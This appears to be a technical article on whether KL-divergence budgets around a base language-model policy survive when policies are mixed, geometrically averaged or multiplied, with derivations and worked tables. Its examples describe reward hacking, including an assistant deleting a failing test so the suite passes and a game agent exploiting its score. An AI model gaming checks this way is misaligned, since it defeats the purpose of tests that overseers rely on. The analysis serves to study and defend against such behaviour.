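# Do KL bounds on policies survive when the policies are combined?

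## Base policies, divergence budgets and ways of combining policies

Developers of language models often train several assistants from one base model and then merge them to combine their skills. For example, one assistant might learn to write software and another to follow safety rules, while a penalty during training keeps each close to the base model. If each assistant is within a fixed distance of the base model, is the merged assistant within a comparable distance? The answer depends on how distance is measured and how the assistants are merged, so both need exact definitions first.

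Developers already combine policies in practice. Reflection merged an agentic expert, for coding and tool use, and an alignment expert into one model, as its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) merged six specialists that had branched from one checkpoint, a saved state of a model's parameters. Averaging the parameters recovered 24% of the specialists' average gain over the checkpoint, while their own recipe recovered 97%. That recipe relies on distillation, in which the merged model generates responses and learns to match the token probabilities that the specialist for each domain assigns to them. Neither method produces a policy that is a simple function of the specialists' output probabilities, which makes the result hard to analyze. The theory therefore starts from simpler rules: average the probabilities, multiply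 them, or let the policies act in turn.

### Measuring departure from a base policy

A policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation, or state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The base policy, written π0, is the shared reference for measuring how far every other policy departs.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to deal with a failing test, and the assistant has four possible actions. Assistant A's training favors quick patches, assistant B's favors thorough rewrites, and both reward a passing test suite. The numbers below are invented.

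| Action | Base policy π0 | Assistant A | A ÷ π0 | Assistant B | B ÷ π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the cause and stop | 0.48 | 0.24 | 1/2 | 0.24 | 1/2 |
| Patch the function | 0.24 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.12 | 1/2 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1/2 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Delete the test | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.16 | 4 |

The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) of a policy π from the base policy is the average, under π, of the log of the probability ratio:

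KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π0(a)]

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. For assistant A the sum is 0.24 ln ½ + 0.48 ln 2 + 0.12 ln ½ + 0.16 ln 4, or about 0.305 nats, and assistant B has the same total. A KL budget is the largest KL divergence from the base policy that a policy may have, so both assistants fit a budget of 0.31 nats. The order of the two arguments matters, because the divergence can be finite when a policy drops one of the base policy's actions but is infinite when it takes an action that the base policy never takes.

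The max-divergence is the log of the largest ratio, over all actions, of new probability to base probability. Here it is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because of the deleted test. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat both measures as Rényi divergences, with KL at order 1 and max-divergence at order infinity. The Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so a policy's KL divergence is at most its max-divergence.

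Max-divergence can be much larger than KL divergence. For example, a policy might take a disastrous action 1% of the time when the base policy takes it one time in a million, and otherwise keep the base policy's proportions. Its KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, well inside the budget above. Its max-divergence is 9.2 nats, the natural log of the ten-thousandfold increase in the action's probability. A max-divergence of at most k caps the probability of every event, however rare, at e^k times its base probability. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) states this bound, with powers of two instead of e, for a copyright safeguard that limits how much more likely a model is to reproduce a work than a reference model that was not trained on it.

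### Why designers limit the departure

Training usually optimizes a proxy reward, a score that may differ from what the designers want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to maximize its score in the boat-racing game Coastrunners by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, never finishing the race. In the table, the proxy is a passing test suite and the loophole is to delete the test. A base policy that imitates competent people seldom uses such loopholes, and a policy close to it should seldom use them either. This works without anyone vetting individual actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares it to drawing an apple at random from a large heap in which one is rotten.

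*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains that KL divergence suits the purpose because it grows large when a policy raises an action's probability from negligible to substantial, a change that may barely affect other common distances. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) adds that the reward a policy earns after subtracting the KL penalty is a lower bound on its expected reward under a set of altered reward functions, so the penalty also hedges against a misspecified reward.

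All of this depends on the quality of the base policy. Cohen and colleagues studied a base policy that is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Such an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviors in situations it has never seen. They proved that a policy can use these behaviors to get nearly maximal reward at a small KL divergence from the base policy, even when the trusted people would never act that way.

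Some current training also omits the penalty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set its weight to zero in their experiments in *When All Rollouts Fail*. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note that a model typically stays close to the base policy anyway if training starts there and stops well short of convergence. That may well be true, but it doesn't provide a number that could be applied to a merged model.

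### The KL-regularized optimum

The usual training objective subtracts a penalty from the expected reward R:

J(π) = E_π[R] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

The coefficient β > 0 is the price of one nat of divergence in units of reward. The best policy has a closed form, and the proof is short. Multiply each base probability by exp(R(a)/β), add up the results to get the normalizer Z, and divide by it:

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z

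Taking logs gives R(a) = β ln [π*(a)/π0(a)] + β ln Z. Put this into J, and the base policy cancels:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula from this one fact and traces how it arose in control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model training.

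Both assistants in the table are optima of this kind. Let assistant A's rewards for the four actions be 0, 2, 0 and 3, let assistant B's be 0, 0, 2 and 3, and set β = 1/ln 2, about 1.44, so that each point of reward doubles an action's weight. For A, the weighted base probabilities are 0.48, 0.96, 0.24 and 0.32. They add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 gives A's column. Nicolicioiu and colleagues stress that actions with equal rewards keep their base proportions. Reporting and rewriting both have reward 0 for A, for example, so reporting remains twice as likely as rewriting.

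With β fixed, the optimal policy's KL divergence depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all of A's rewards raises it from 0.305 to 1.03 nats. The developer can instead set a hard budget ε and maximize E_π[R] among policies with KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ ε. With a Lagrange multiplier β on the constraint, the objective is again J up to a constant, so when the constraint binds, the solution has the same exponential form, with β set so that the divergence equals ε. Doubling the rewards then doubles β and leaves the policy unchanged.

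He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, enforce a hard KL budget during generation. At each token, they choose the distribution closest to a more capable but riskier model from those within a given KL divergence of a safe model. They find the constraint's multiplier with a one-dimensional numerical search.

A quantilizer is another way to optimize mildly. It ranks actions by a utility function and samples from the base policy restricted to the top fraction q of them. If the proxy reward leaves out some unknown, non-negative harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

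### From single actions to trajectories

An assistant takes many actions in a row. A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions, or of tokens, that a policy produces. Its probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment's factors are the same whichever policy is acting, so they cancel from the ratio:

ln [P_π(τ) / P_π0(τ)] = Σ_t ln [π(a_t | s_t) / π0(a_t | s_t)]

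Averaging both sides over the trajectories that π produces gives the chain rule:

KL(P_π ‖ P_π0) = E_π [ Σ_t KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π0(· | s_t)) ]

The KL divergence of a trajectory is the expected sum of its per-step divergences. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 5 nats, so a divergence budget is ambiguous unless it is defined as per step or per trajectory.

The exponential optimum also holds when a language model's whole output takes the place of a single action, as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows by the same derivation. The formula changes slightly when applied token by token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an optimal policy that multiplies each base probability by exp(Q/β), where Q is the best value attainable after that token, counting later rewards and penalties.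 The immediate reward is not enough, because a token that earns no reward itself can still lead to a good answer.

The chain rule also shows that "within budget" can mean two things. A per-state budget requires KL(π(· | s) ‖ π0(· | s)) ≤ ε in every state s. An average budget requires only that the expected KL over the states π visits be at most ε. Average budgets are common in reinforcement learning. Brekelmans and colleagues weight the penalty by the policy's own state visits, and *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) limits the expected change over a distribution of states.

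An average budget is much looser. A policy that always deletes the test has a divergence of ln 25, or 3.22 nats, in that state. Under an average budget of 0.305 nats, an assistant could do this in about 9% of the states it visits if it matched the base policy in all the others. An average budget puts no limit on what the assistant does in states it never visits. This is harmless while the assistant acts alone, but when two policies act in turn, one can lead the other into states that the other would never have reached by itself.

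Other definitions fall between these two or are stricter than the average. Cohen et al. take the worst case over everything the agent might observe, but average over its actions. He et al. cap the running total along each text. They divide the budget for the whole output into equal allowances per token and carry forward whatever earlier tokens left unused, so after ten tokens on which the two models agree, the eleventh may use up to eleven allowances. The limit on each token therefore varies, but the total never exceeds the budget on any text. They also start with a smaller budget when the prompt itself looks memorized.

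### Three ways to combine probabilities

A mixture is a weighted average of two policies' action probabilities, w π1(a) + (1 − w) π2(a), with w between 0 and 1. For a single action, this is the same as choosing π1 with probability w and π2 otherwise, then sampling the action from the chosen policy.

A geometric average of two policies is a weighted product, π1(a)^w π2(a)^(1−w). These products generally don't sum to one across actions, so the last step is to divide each by their sum, the normalizer Z. For assistants A and B with w = ½, the products are 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so Z is 0.88. Z is small when the policies overlap little, because an action that is very unlikely under either policy adds little to the sum.

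The full product starts from the base policy and multiplies it by every part's probability ratio to it, then rescales:

π0(a) × [π1(a)/π0(a)] × [π2(a)/π0(a)] / Z

For the two assistants, the unscaled values are 0.12, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.64, with Z = 1.24. The table gives all three combinations, with equal weights for the two averages.

| Action | Base policy π0 | Mixture | Geometric average | Full product |
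|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the cause and stop | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.273 | 0.097 |
| Patch the function | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.194 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.194 |
| Delete the test | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.182 | 0.516 |

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes merging specialists using the difference between each one's log-probability and its base model's, which is the log of the ratio in the full product. Where a specialist has no published base model, the developers substitute one from an earlier version. The ratio then measures departure from a different reference, so the formula above, which assumes one shared π0, no longer applies without modification.

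The full product looks arbitrary until the parts are KL-regularized optima. Suppose π1 is the optimum for reward R1 and π2 the optimum for R2, both with the same base policy and the same β. The ratio π1(a)/π0(a) is then exp(R1(a)/β) divided by a constant, and likewise for π2. Multiplying the ratios adds the exponents:

π0(a) exp(R1(a)/β) exp(R2(a)/β) = π0(a) exp([R1(a) + R2(a)]/β)

After rescaling, this is the KL-regularized optimum for the summed reward R1 + R2 at the same β. This matches the table, where the two assistants' rewards add up to 0, 2, 2 and 6. Doubling each base probability once per point gives 0.48, 0.96, 0.96 and 2.56, which total 4.96, so the probability of deleting the test is 2.56/4.96, or 51.6%. By the same algebra, the geometric average is the optimum for the weighted average of the rewards, which gives deletion 3 points instead of 6.

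## Mixtures: when averaging probabilities keeps the budget

Assistants A and B are each 0.305 nats from the base policy. Their equal mixture is only 0.24 ln ½ + 0.60 ln 1.25 + 0.16 ln 4 = 0.189 nats from it, because the assistants' changes to the base policy partly cancel. A doubles the share of patches and halves the share of rewrites, and B does the opposite, so the mixture increases both shares by only 25%. Both assistants delete the test equally often, so the mixture deletes it just as often.

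### The mixture identity

Let m be the mixture of k policies π1, …, πk with weights w1, …, wk. For any action, the log ratio of a part to the base policy splits in two:

ln [πi(a)/π0(a)] = ln [πi(a)/m(a)] + ln [m(a)/π0(a)]

Average both sides over the actions that πi takes, then take the weighted average over the parts. The left side becomes the parts' average KL divergence from the base policy, and the first term on the right becomes their average KL divergence from the mixture. In the last term, the quantity inside the logarithm is the same for every part, and the weighted average of the parts is m itself, so this term becomes KL(m ‖ π0). Rearranging gives:

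KL(m ‖ π0) = Σ wi KL(πi ‖ π0) − Σ wi KL(πi ‖ m)

The second sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the parts. It is never negative, so a mixture's KL divergence never exceeds the weighted average of its parts' divergences. If every part is within a budget ε, so is the mixture. This holds whatever the base policy, rewards or training method. For the two assistants, the mixture's KL divergence is 0.116 nats below the weighted average.

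The saving is also limited. The mixture gives each action at least wi times the probability that πi gives it, so the ratio πi(a)/m(a) is at most 1/wi and KL(πi ‖ m) is at most ln(1/wi). The weighted average of these limits is the entropy of the weights, which is at most ln k for k policies. Mixing two policies therefore saves at most 0.69 nats, and mixing six saves at most 1.79. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, treats the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the information that one draw carries about which component it came from. This explains the limit, because the information an action carries about which policy was chosen can't exceed the entropy of that choice.

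The saving can be the whole divergence or nothing. Suppose the base policy is uniform over 100 actions, policy 1 is uniform over the first 50, and policy 2 is uniform over the other 50. Both policies have a KL divergence of ln 2 (0.69 nats) from the base policy. Each action can come from only one of the two policies, so the saving is the full ln 2, and the equal mixture is exactly the base policy. Mixing two identical policies saves nothing, because the mixture is the same policy.

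A small divergence for the mixture is therefore weak evidence that the policies in it have small divergences. If an equal mixture of two policies has a divergence of 0.1 nats, the divergences of the two policies could still average 0.79 nats.

When the base policy is uniform, a policy's KL divergence from it is a constant minus the policy's entropy. The saving is then the mixture's entropy minus the parts' average entropy, which is how *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) introduces the quantity. In *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) use the matching bounds to estimate a mixture's entropy, which is at least the parts' average and exceeds it by at most the entropy of the weights. They point out that these bounds ignore how much the parts overlap, which makes them poor training targets. Ignoring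 overlap is an advantage when checking a budget, because the upper bound can be used without comparing the parts.

### Max-divergence

The mixture's probability ratio m(a)/π0(a) is the weighted average of the parts' ratios, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If every part's max-divergence is within some limit, the mixture's is too. For example, quantilizers have ratios of at most 1/q, so mixtures of them do too. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the distributions within a given Rényi divergence of a fixed reference form a convex set at every order from one (KL divergence) to infinity (max-divergence).

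With max-divergence, though, a mixture is only guaranteed not to exceed the largest of its parts' values, and it may exceed their average. The policy from the previous section that makes a disaster 10,000 times as likely has a max-divergence of 9.2 nats. In an even mixture of that policy and the base policy, the disaster is still about 5,000 times as likely as under the base policy. The mixture's max-divergence is 8.5 nats, while the average of the two parts is 4.6. In general, if a policy has weight w in a mixture, the mixture's max-divergence is at most ln(1/w) lower than the policy's.

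### Drawing once or redrawing at every step

For a single action, averaging the policies' probabilities is equivalent to picking one policy at random. Over a whole trajectory, Baram and colleagues call it an episodic mixture if one policy is picked at the start and acts throughout, and a step mixture if a policy is picked again after every step or every few steps. Averaging two language models' token probabilities with fixed weights at every token is therefore a step mixture, while picking one of the models at random for each response is an episodic mixture.

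When a part is drawn once and used for the whole episode, the probability of each trajectory is the weighted average of its probabilities under the parts, so the mixture identity applies to whole trajectories. The total KL divergence is at most the average of the parts' totals, and it falls below that average by at most ln k, however long the trajectory is. Per-state budgets also hold, because after any history the episodic mixture acts as a mixture of the parts, weighted by the probability, given that history, that each part was the one drawn.

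These weights change with the history, so the episodic mixture usually isn't a function of the current state alone. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) explains that this is because the actions are no longer independent given the states. For instance, if the coding assistant patched the last function, assistant A is probably the one running and will probably patch the next function too.

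Redrawing the policy at every step is just as safe under a per-state budget. The identity applies in each state, so the mixture stays within ε there, and by the chain rule its total over T steps is at most Tε. The weights can depend on the state, so a selector can switch between policies freely without breaking the budget. *HCPO* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trains a team of agents this way, with a "conductor" that draws a new instruction for the team at every step, based on the state. It splits the KL divergence between joint policies into one part for the conductor and one for the agents. The conductor's part drops out when the base policy is the same for every instruction.

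Redrawing can bring a mixture closer to the base policy than drawing once. Suppose the assistants face ten unrelated failing tests, each with the same four options, and no choice affects the next test. If we redraw the assistant for each test, the KL divergence from the base policy is ten times 0.189, or 1.89 nats. If we draw once, it is ten times 0.305 minus at most 0.69, so at least 2.36 nats. The difference is the statistical dependence among the ten actions when one assistant chooses them all. Balsubramani derives a similar balance for random samples conditioned on an event made of separate pieces: the dependence among n draws is the average dependence within the pieces, plus n times the Jensen–Shannon divergence of a single draw, minus the entropy of the weights.

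The ten tests are a special case because an assistant's actions don't affect later states. When they do, an average budget may no longer hold after redrawing.

### An average budget that redrawing breaks

Suppose an agent first decides whether to enter a state B, and has nothing more to decide if it stays out. In B, it chooses one of e^100 actions, about as many as there are nine-token texts in a vocabulary of 67,000 tokens. The base policy enters B half the time and then chooses uniformly at random among the actions. Policy 1 always enters B and then acts as the base policy does. Policy 2 enters B one time in 1,000 and then always takes the same action.

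| Policy | Chance of entering B | Behavior in B | Total KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.5 | Spreads evenly | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 1 | Spreads evenly | 0.69 |
| Policy 2 | 0.001 | Always the fixed action | 0.79 |
| Even mixture, drawn once | 0.5005 | Fixed action on about 0.1% of visits | 0.046 |
| Even mixture, redrawn | 0.5005 | Fixed action on half of visits | 24.7 |

Policy 1's KL divergence comes entirely from its first decision and equals ln 2 nats. Policy 2's first decision contributes 0.685 nats. Its divergence in B is 100 nats, but it reaches B so rarely that this adds only 0.1 nats to its total. Both policies are therefore within an average budget of 0.8 nats.

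If a coin toss at the start picks one policy for the whole trajectory, the mixture identity implies that the mixture's KL divergence is at most 0.74 nats, the average of the two policies' divergences. The actual divergence is 0.046 nats, because the policy can almost always be identified from the trajectory, which makes the reduction from that average close to ln 2.

If the coin is tossed again after the first decision, the mixture still enters B about half the time, nearly always because policy 1 made the first decision. But policy 2 now makes the second decision on half of those visits. The divergence in B is ½ ln ½ + ½ ln(½e^100), or 49.3 nats, and about half of all trajectories incur it. The total is 24.7 nats, more than 30 times the divergence of either policy.

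No fixed multiple of the budget bounds the redrawn mixture's KL. If B has e^L actions and policy 2 enters B with probability 0.1/L, policy 2's KL stays under 0.8 nats however large L is, while the redrawn mixture's KL is about L/4.

A per-state budget of 0.8 nats would have excluded policy 2, which diverges by 100 nats in B. A max-divergence limit on whole trajectories is less reliable. It would exclude this version of policy 2, which makes one trajectory e^93.8 times as likely as the base policy does. But if policy 2 entered B with probability e^−100 instead, both policies would have a max-divergence of about ln 2 over whole trajectories, while the redrawn mixture's would be 99.3 nats.

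The problem comes from measuring each policy on the states it visits by itself, which is easy to overlook. For example, the training objective of Baram and colleagues averages each component's reward over that component's own state visits, which is exact for an episodic mixture. But their algorithm redraws the component at every step, so the states it visits come from the mixture.

An average over a fixed set of states doesn't have this problem, because the identity holds in each state and the weight on each state stays the same. Policy 2 would score about 51 nats over the states the base policy visits and fail the budget at once. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use a budget of this type in *SB-TRPO* to limit how far each training update moves a policy. They average the KL divergence over the states that the current policy visits, with the current policy as the first argument and the new one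 as the second. KL divergence is convex in its second argument too, and they prove that mixing the current policy with any policy inside the limit gives another policy inside it.

### Weights that keep an average budget

Redrawing can also keep an average budget over each policy's own visits if the weights are right. In the example, policy 1 accounts for 99.9% of the visits that the two policies make to B, so it should make 99.9% of the decisions there. Let di(s) be the expected number of visits that πi makes to state s. The weight of πi in that state is then its share of the visits:

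λi(s) = wi di(s) / Σj wj dj(s)

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives these weights from Bayes' rule and notes that the resulting policy visits every state as often as the episodic mixture does. The budget follows in one step. Write the mixture identity in state s with weights λi(s), multiply it by the mixture's visits d(s) = Σ wi di(s), and add up the states:

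Σs d(s) KL(m(·|s) ‖ π0(·|s)) = Σi wi Σs di(s) KL(πi(·|s) ‖ π0(·|s)) − Σi wi Σs di(s) KL(πi(·|s) ‖ m(·|s))

The left side is the mixture's expected total divergence. The first term on the right is the average of the parts' totals, and the second term can only reduce it. In the example, the result is again 0.046 nats. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains the same second term for two policies when measuring the curvature of an entropy penalty as a function of visit frequencies.

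*A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) derives the bound by treating the average KL divergence as a function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. This function is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. With the base policy fixed, the gap is convex, so averaging the frequencies of several policies gives a KL divergence no larger than the average of theirs. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that the KL divergence is also a Bregman divergence when visits are discounted.

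Wagner and colleagues use these visit-based mixtures in their convergence proof because the mixture's expected reward and expected safety cost are exactly the weighted averages of the component policies' values. Redrawing with constant weights does not guarantee this equality.

Matching visit frequencies is weaker than matching trajectories. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives the example of a policy that repeats one action exactly n times and then stops. A policy that stops with a fixed probability at each step has the same expected visits, but its trajectories vary in length. The visit-based weights therefore guarantee the average KL divergence but not a trajectory's max-divergence.

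In most environments a developer would have to estimate the visit frequencies, but for language models they are easy to compute. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so di(s) is the probability that model i assigns to the text so far. The developer can multiply each model's token probabilities during generation and use the products to set the weights. The responses then have the same distribution as if one model were drawn for each response, even though both models contribute at every token.

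### Todorov's composition rule

In one class of control problems, the optimization determines the right weights. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) studies agents that directly choose the probabilities of their next state. In each state, an agent incurs a running cost q(s) plus the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from the passive dynamics, which describe what happens without control. It also incurs a final cost f(s) when it reaches a terminal state. The passive dynamics correspond to the base policy. Text generation fits this setup, with the base model as the passive dynamics and the final cost determined by the finished text.

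Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onward, and define the desirability of the state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)). Todorov shows that the optimal policy and the desirability satisfy:

π*(s′|s) = π0(s′|s) z(s′) / Σx π0(x|s) z(x)

exp(q(s)) z(s) = Σx π0(x|s) z(x)

The second equation is linear in z, so sums of solutions are solutions. Take K problems with the same passive dynamics, running cost and terminal states, which differ only in their final costs fk. Define a new problem by adding up the terminal desirabilities with positive weights:

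exp(−f(s)) = Σk wk exp(−fk(s))

By linearity, the new problem's desirability is z(s) = Σk wk zk(s) in every state. Todorov deduces that the problem's optimal policy mixes the K optimal policies, with weights λk(s) = wk zk(s)/z(s) that depend on the state.

To see that this is a mixture over whole trajectories, put the second equation into the first. Each step of policy k then multiplies the base probability by exp(−q(s)) zk(s′)/zk(s). Along a trajectory from s0 to a terminal state sT, the intermediate desirabilities cancel:

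Pk(τ) = P0(τ) exp(−Q(τ)) exp(−fk(sT)) / zk(s0)

Here Q(τ) is the total running cost. The same formula holds for the new problem, with f and z in place of fk and zk. Replacing exp(−f(sT)) with the weighted sum that defines it gives:

P(τ) = Σk λk(s0) Pk(τ)

Todorov's composite policy is therefore the same as picking one of the K policies at the start, with probabilities λk(s0), and following it to the end. The weights in later states are the updated probabilities that each policy was the one picked. They depend only on the current state because the shared running cost cancels. By the mixture identity, the composite's KL divergence from the passive dynamics is at most the average of the parts' divergences, weighted by λk(s0), and at least that average minus ln K. The upper bound keeps the composite within the budget whenever every part is within it.

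The two coding assistants are a one-step case. Each point of reward doubles an action's desirability, so the terminal desirabilities are 1, 4, 1 and 8 for A and 1, 1, 4 and 8 for B. Averaging them with equal weights gives 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 8. Multiplying by the base probabilities and rescaling gives 0.24, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.16, which is exactly the equal mixture of A and B.

The new final cost is low wherever any one of the original costs is low, so the composite policy needs to achieve only one of the goals. In Todorov's simulation of an arm with two widely separated targets, the hand goes to one or the other depending on where it starts, and it can switch targets if something pushes it off course. Adding the final costs themselves would make the policy pursue both goals at once, which leads to a product of policies.

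The rule requires the problems to share the same running costs and the parts to have positive desirabilities. If the running costs differed, the factor exp(−Q(τ)) would differ between the parts, and the probability that a given policy is being followed would depend on the whole path. An episodic mixture would still keep the budget, but Todorov's formula would no longer give an optimal policy. Positivity can fail when many solutions are compressed into fewer building blocks, which Todorov suggests doing with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large matrix. Some of the resulting blocks take negative values, so they aren't the desirability of any policy and have no KL budget to carry over to the combination.

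## Products: why multiplying policies can break the budget

A product of policies can have a KL divergence from the base policy many times the average of its parts' divergences, whereas a mixture's never exceeds that average. How far the product exceeds the average depends largely on whether the parts change the same things about the base policy, which takes little algebra to show for Gaussian policies.

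### Full products of Gaussian policies

Gaussian policies are common in reinforcement learning for continuous control. They draw each action, such as a steering angle, from a normal distribution. If two Gaussian policies have the same fixed variance, the KL divergence between them depends only on the squared distance between their means (*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, 2026).

Suppose the base policy is N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a part shifts the mean to μ. The part's log-ratio, which is the log of the ratio of its probability to the base policy's, is μx − μ²/2 for an action x. The part's actions have mean μ, so averaging the log-ratio over them gives a KL divergence of μ²/2. A shift of 1 therefore gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats.

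A full product adds the parts' log-ratios. If four parts each shift the same coordinate by 1, the sum is 4x − 2, which is the log-ratio of a shift of 4, up to a constant that normalizing removes. The product is N(4,1), and its KL divergence is 4²/2 = 8 nats. If the action has four coordinates and each part shifts a different one by 1, the product shifts every coordinate by 1, and its KL divergence is only 2 nats. Equal and opposite shifts of the same coordinate cancel, leaving the base policy.

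| Parts | KL of full product (nats) | KL of geometric average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Four, shifting the same coordinate by 1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Four, shifting separate coordinates by 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Two, shifting one coordinate by +1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows follow from one formula, in which μi is the vector of shifts that part i makes:

KL = ½ |Σi μi|² = Σi ½ |μi|² + Σi<j μi · μj

The first sum is the total of the parts' divergences. The dot products are positive when the parts shift in similar directions and negative when they shift in opposing ones. In the worst case, all n shifts are identical, and the product's divergence is n² times that of one part. To keep a product of four Gaussian parts within 0.5 nats whatever their directions, a developer would have to limit each part to 0.5/16, or about 0.03 nats.

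This limit depends on the variances being equal. Suppose two parts keep the mean at 0 but double the variance, so each has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base. Each log-ratio is x²/4 plus a constant, and together they cancel the −x²/2 in the log of the base density. The result is constant over the whole real line, so its integral is infinite and the full product doesn't exist.

### Parts that change different things

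The second row of the table holds for much more than Gaussians. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) studies full products of image generators, with a "background" distribution in the role of the base policy. It assumes that the coordinates split into blocks that are independent under the background, and that each part redraws only its own block. The full product then draws each block from the part that redraws it. Van Erven and Harremoës show that divergences add up over independent coordinates, so under these assumptions the product's KL divergence is exactly the sum of the parts' KL divergences.

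Bradley and colleagues prove that the product behaves the same way when the blocks aren't visible in the raw output and appear only after an invertible change of variables, even an unknown one. KL divergence doesn't change under such a transformation, so the divergences still add. In their examples, "photo of a dog" combines well with "photo, with red hat" but gives odd results with "photo of a horse", because the dog and horse prompts both control the subject.

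The choice of background matters as much as the choice of parts. In one experiment, each part placed a single object at its own location. When the background was an empty scene, the product showed several objects. Quality fell as more were added, partly because objects cast shadows on each other's regions. When the background already contained one object at a random location, the product often showed no objects.

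Even when the KL divergences only add up, the product of several policies can make a joint event much more likely. Suppose the base policy samples four independent Gaussian coordinates, and all four exceed 2 about three times in ten million. Each policy in the product makes that event 7 times as likely on its own, but the product makes it about 2,400 times as likely. This matters if the harm requires all four changes together.

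Specialists that look unrelated in their parameters can still favor the same responses, which raises the KL of a full product. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained 20 copies of a small language model, each to increase a different property of text, such as formality or readability. The parameter updates were nearly orthogonal, but the log-ratios varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did.

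*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the same problem in combining forecasts. Two forecasters start with a probability of ½ that a coin of unknown bias will land heads. Each sees the coin land heads once and moves to ⅔. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still ⅔, but if they saw different flips, it is ¾. Adding the forecasters' updates, as a full product does, is exactly right when their evidence is independent given the outcome. When they share evidence, adding the updates counts it more than once. Similarly, if four assistants have all learned to make tests pass, a full product of their policies counts that shared lesson repeatedly.

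One compromise is to use exponents between those of the full product and the geometric average. The same thesis reports that exponents of 2/m for m forecasters worked well on real data. With four Gaussian parts, each exponent is ½, and the product's KL is 0.5 nats if the shifts are separate, the same as for a single part, but still 2 nats if they coincide.

### Shared rare actions

Each of the coding assistants from the first section quadruples the chance of deleting the test. Each is 0.305 nats from the base policy, but their full product is 1.08 nats from it, more than the sum of the two divergences.

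The increase can be far larger. The policy from the first section raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 1%, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If we multiply two copies of it, the disaster's weight before normalization is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ × 10⁴ = 100, while everything else has a total weight of 0.98. The product therefore causes the disaster 99% of the time, and its KL divergence is 13.6 nats.

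No fixed multiple of the budget bounds the product's KL divergence in such cases. If the disaster becomes rarer under the base policy while the parts' KL divergences stay the same, the product still chooses the disaster almost every time, so its divergence grows without limit.

We would not detect this by measuring correlations on ordinary samples. When log-ratios are small, a product's KL divergence is roughly half the variance of their sum under the base policy, so covariances take the place of the dot products above. For the disaster, this approximation gives 0.0002 nats instead of 13.6. Hamidieh and colleagues derive a similar approximation for the gap between a product and the policy that training would have produced. They warn that it can fail badly if their samples miss a rare response with a large error, such as an exploit of the reward.

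### Geometric averages can fail too

A geometric average of policies averages their log-ratios instead of adding them. For Gaussian policies with equal variances, the resulting policy's mean is the average of the parts' means, so its KL divergence can't exceed the average of theirs, but this bound isn't guaranteed for other policies.

Suppose a coding assistant can indent a file with tabs (a), indent it with spaces (b), or delete it (c). The base policy deletes the file with a tiny probability δ and otherwise chooses tabs or spaces equally often. Part 1 always prefers tabs, part 2 always prefers spaces, and neither changes the probability of deletion.

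| Action | Base policy | Part 1 | Part 2 | Mixture | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: tabs | (1 − δ)/2 | 1 − δ | 0 | (1 − δ)/2 | 0 |
| b: spaces | (1 − δ)/2 | 0 | 1 − δ | (1 − δ)/2 | 0 |
| c: delete | δ | δ | δ | δ | 1 |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | (1 − δ) ln 2 | (1 − δ) ln 2 | 0 | ln(1/δ) |

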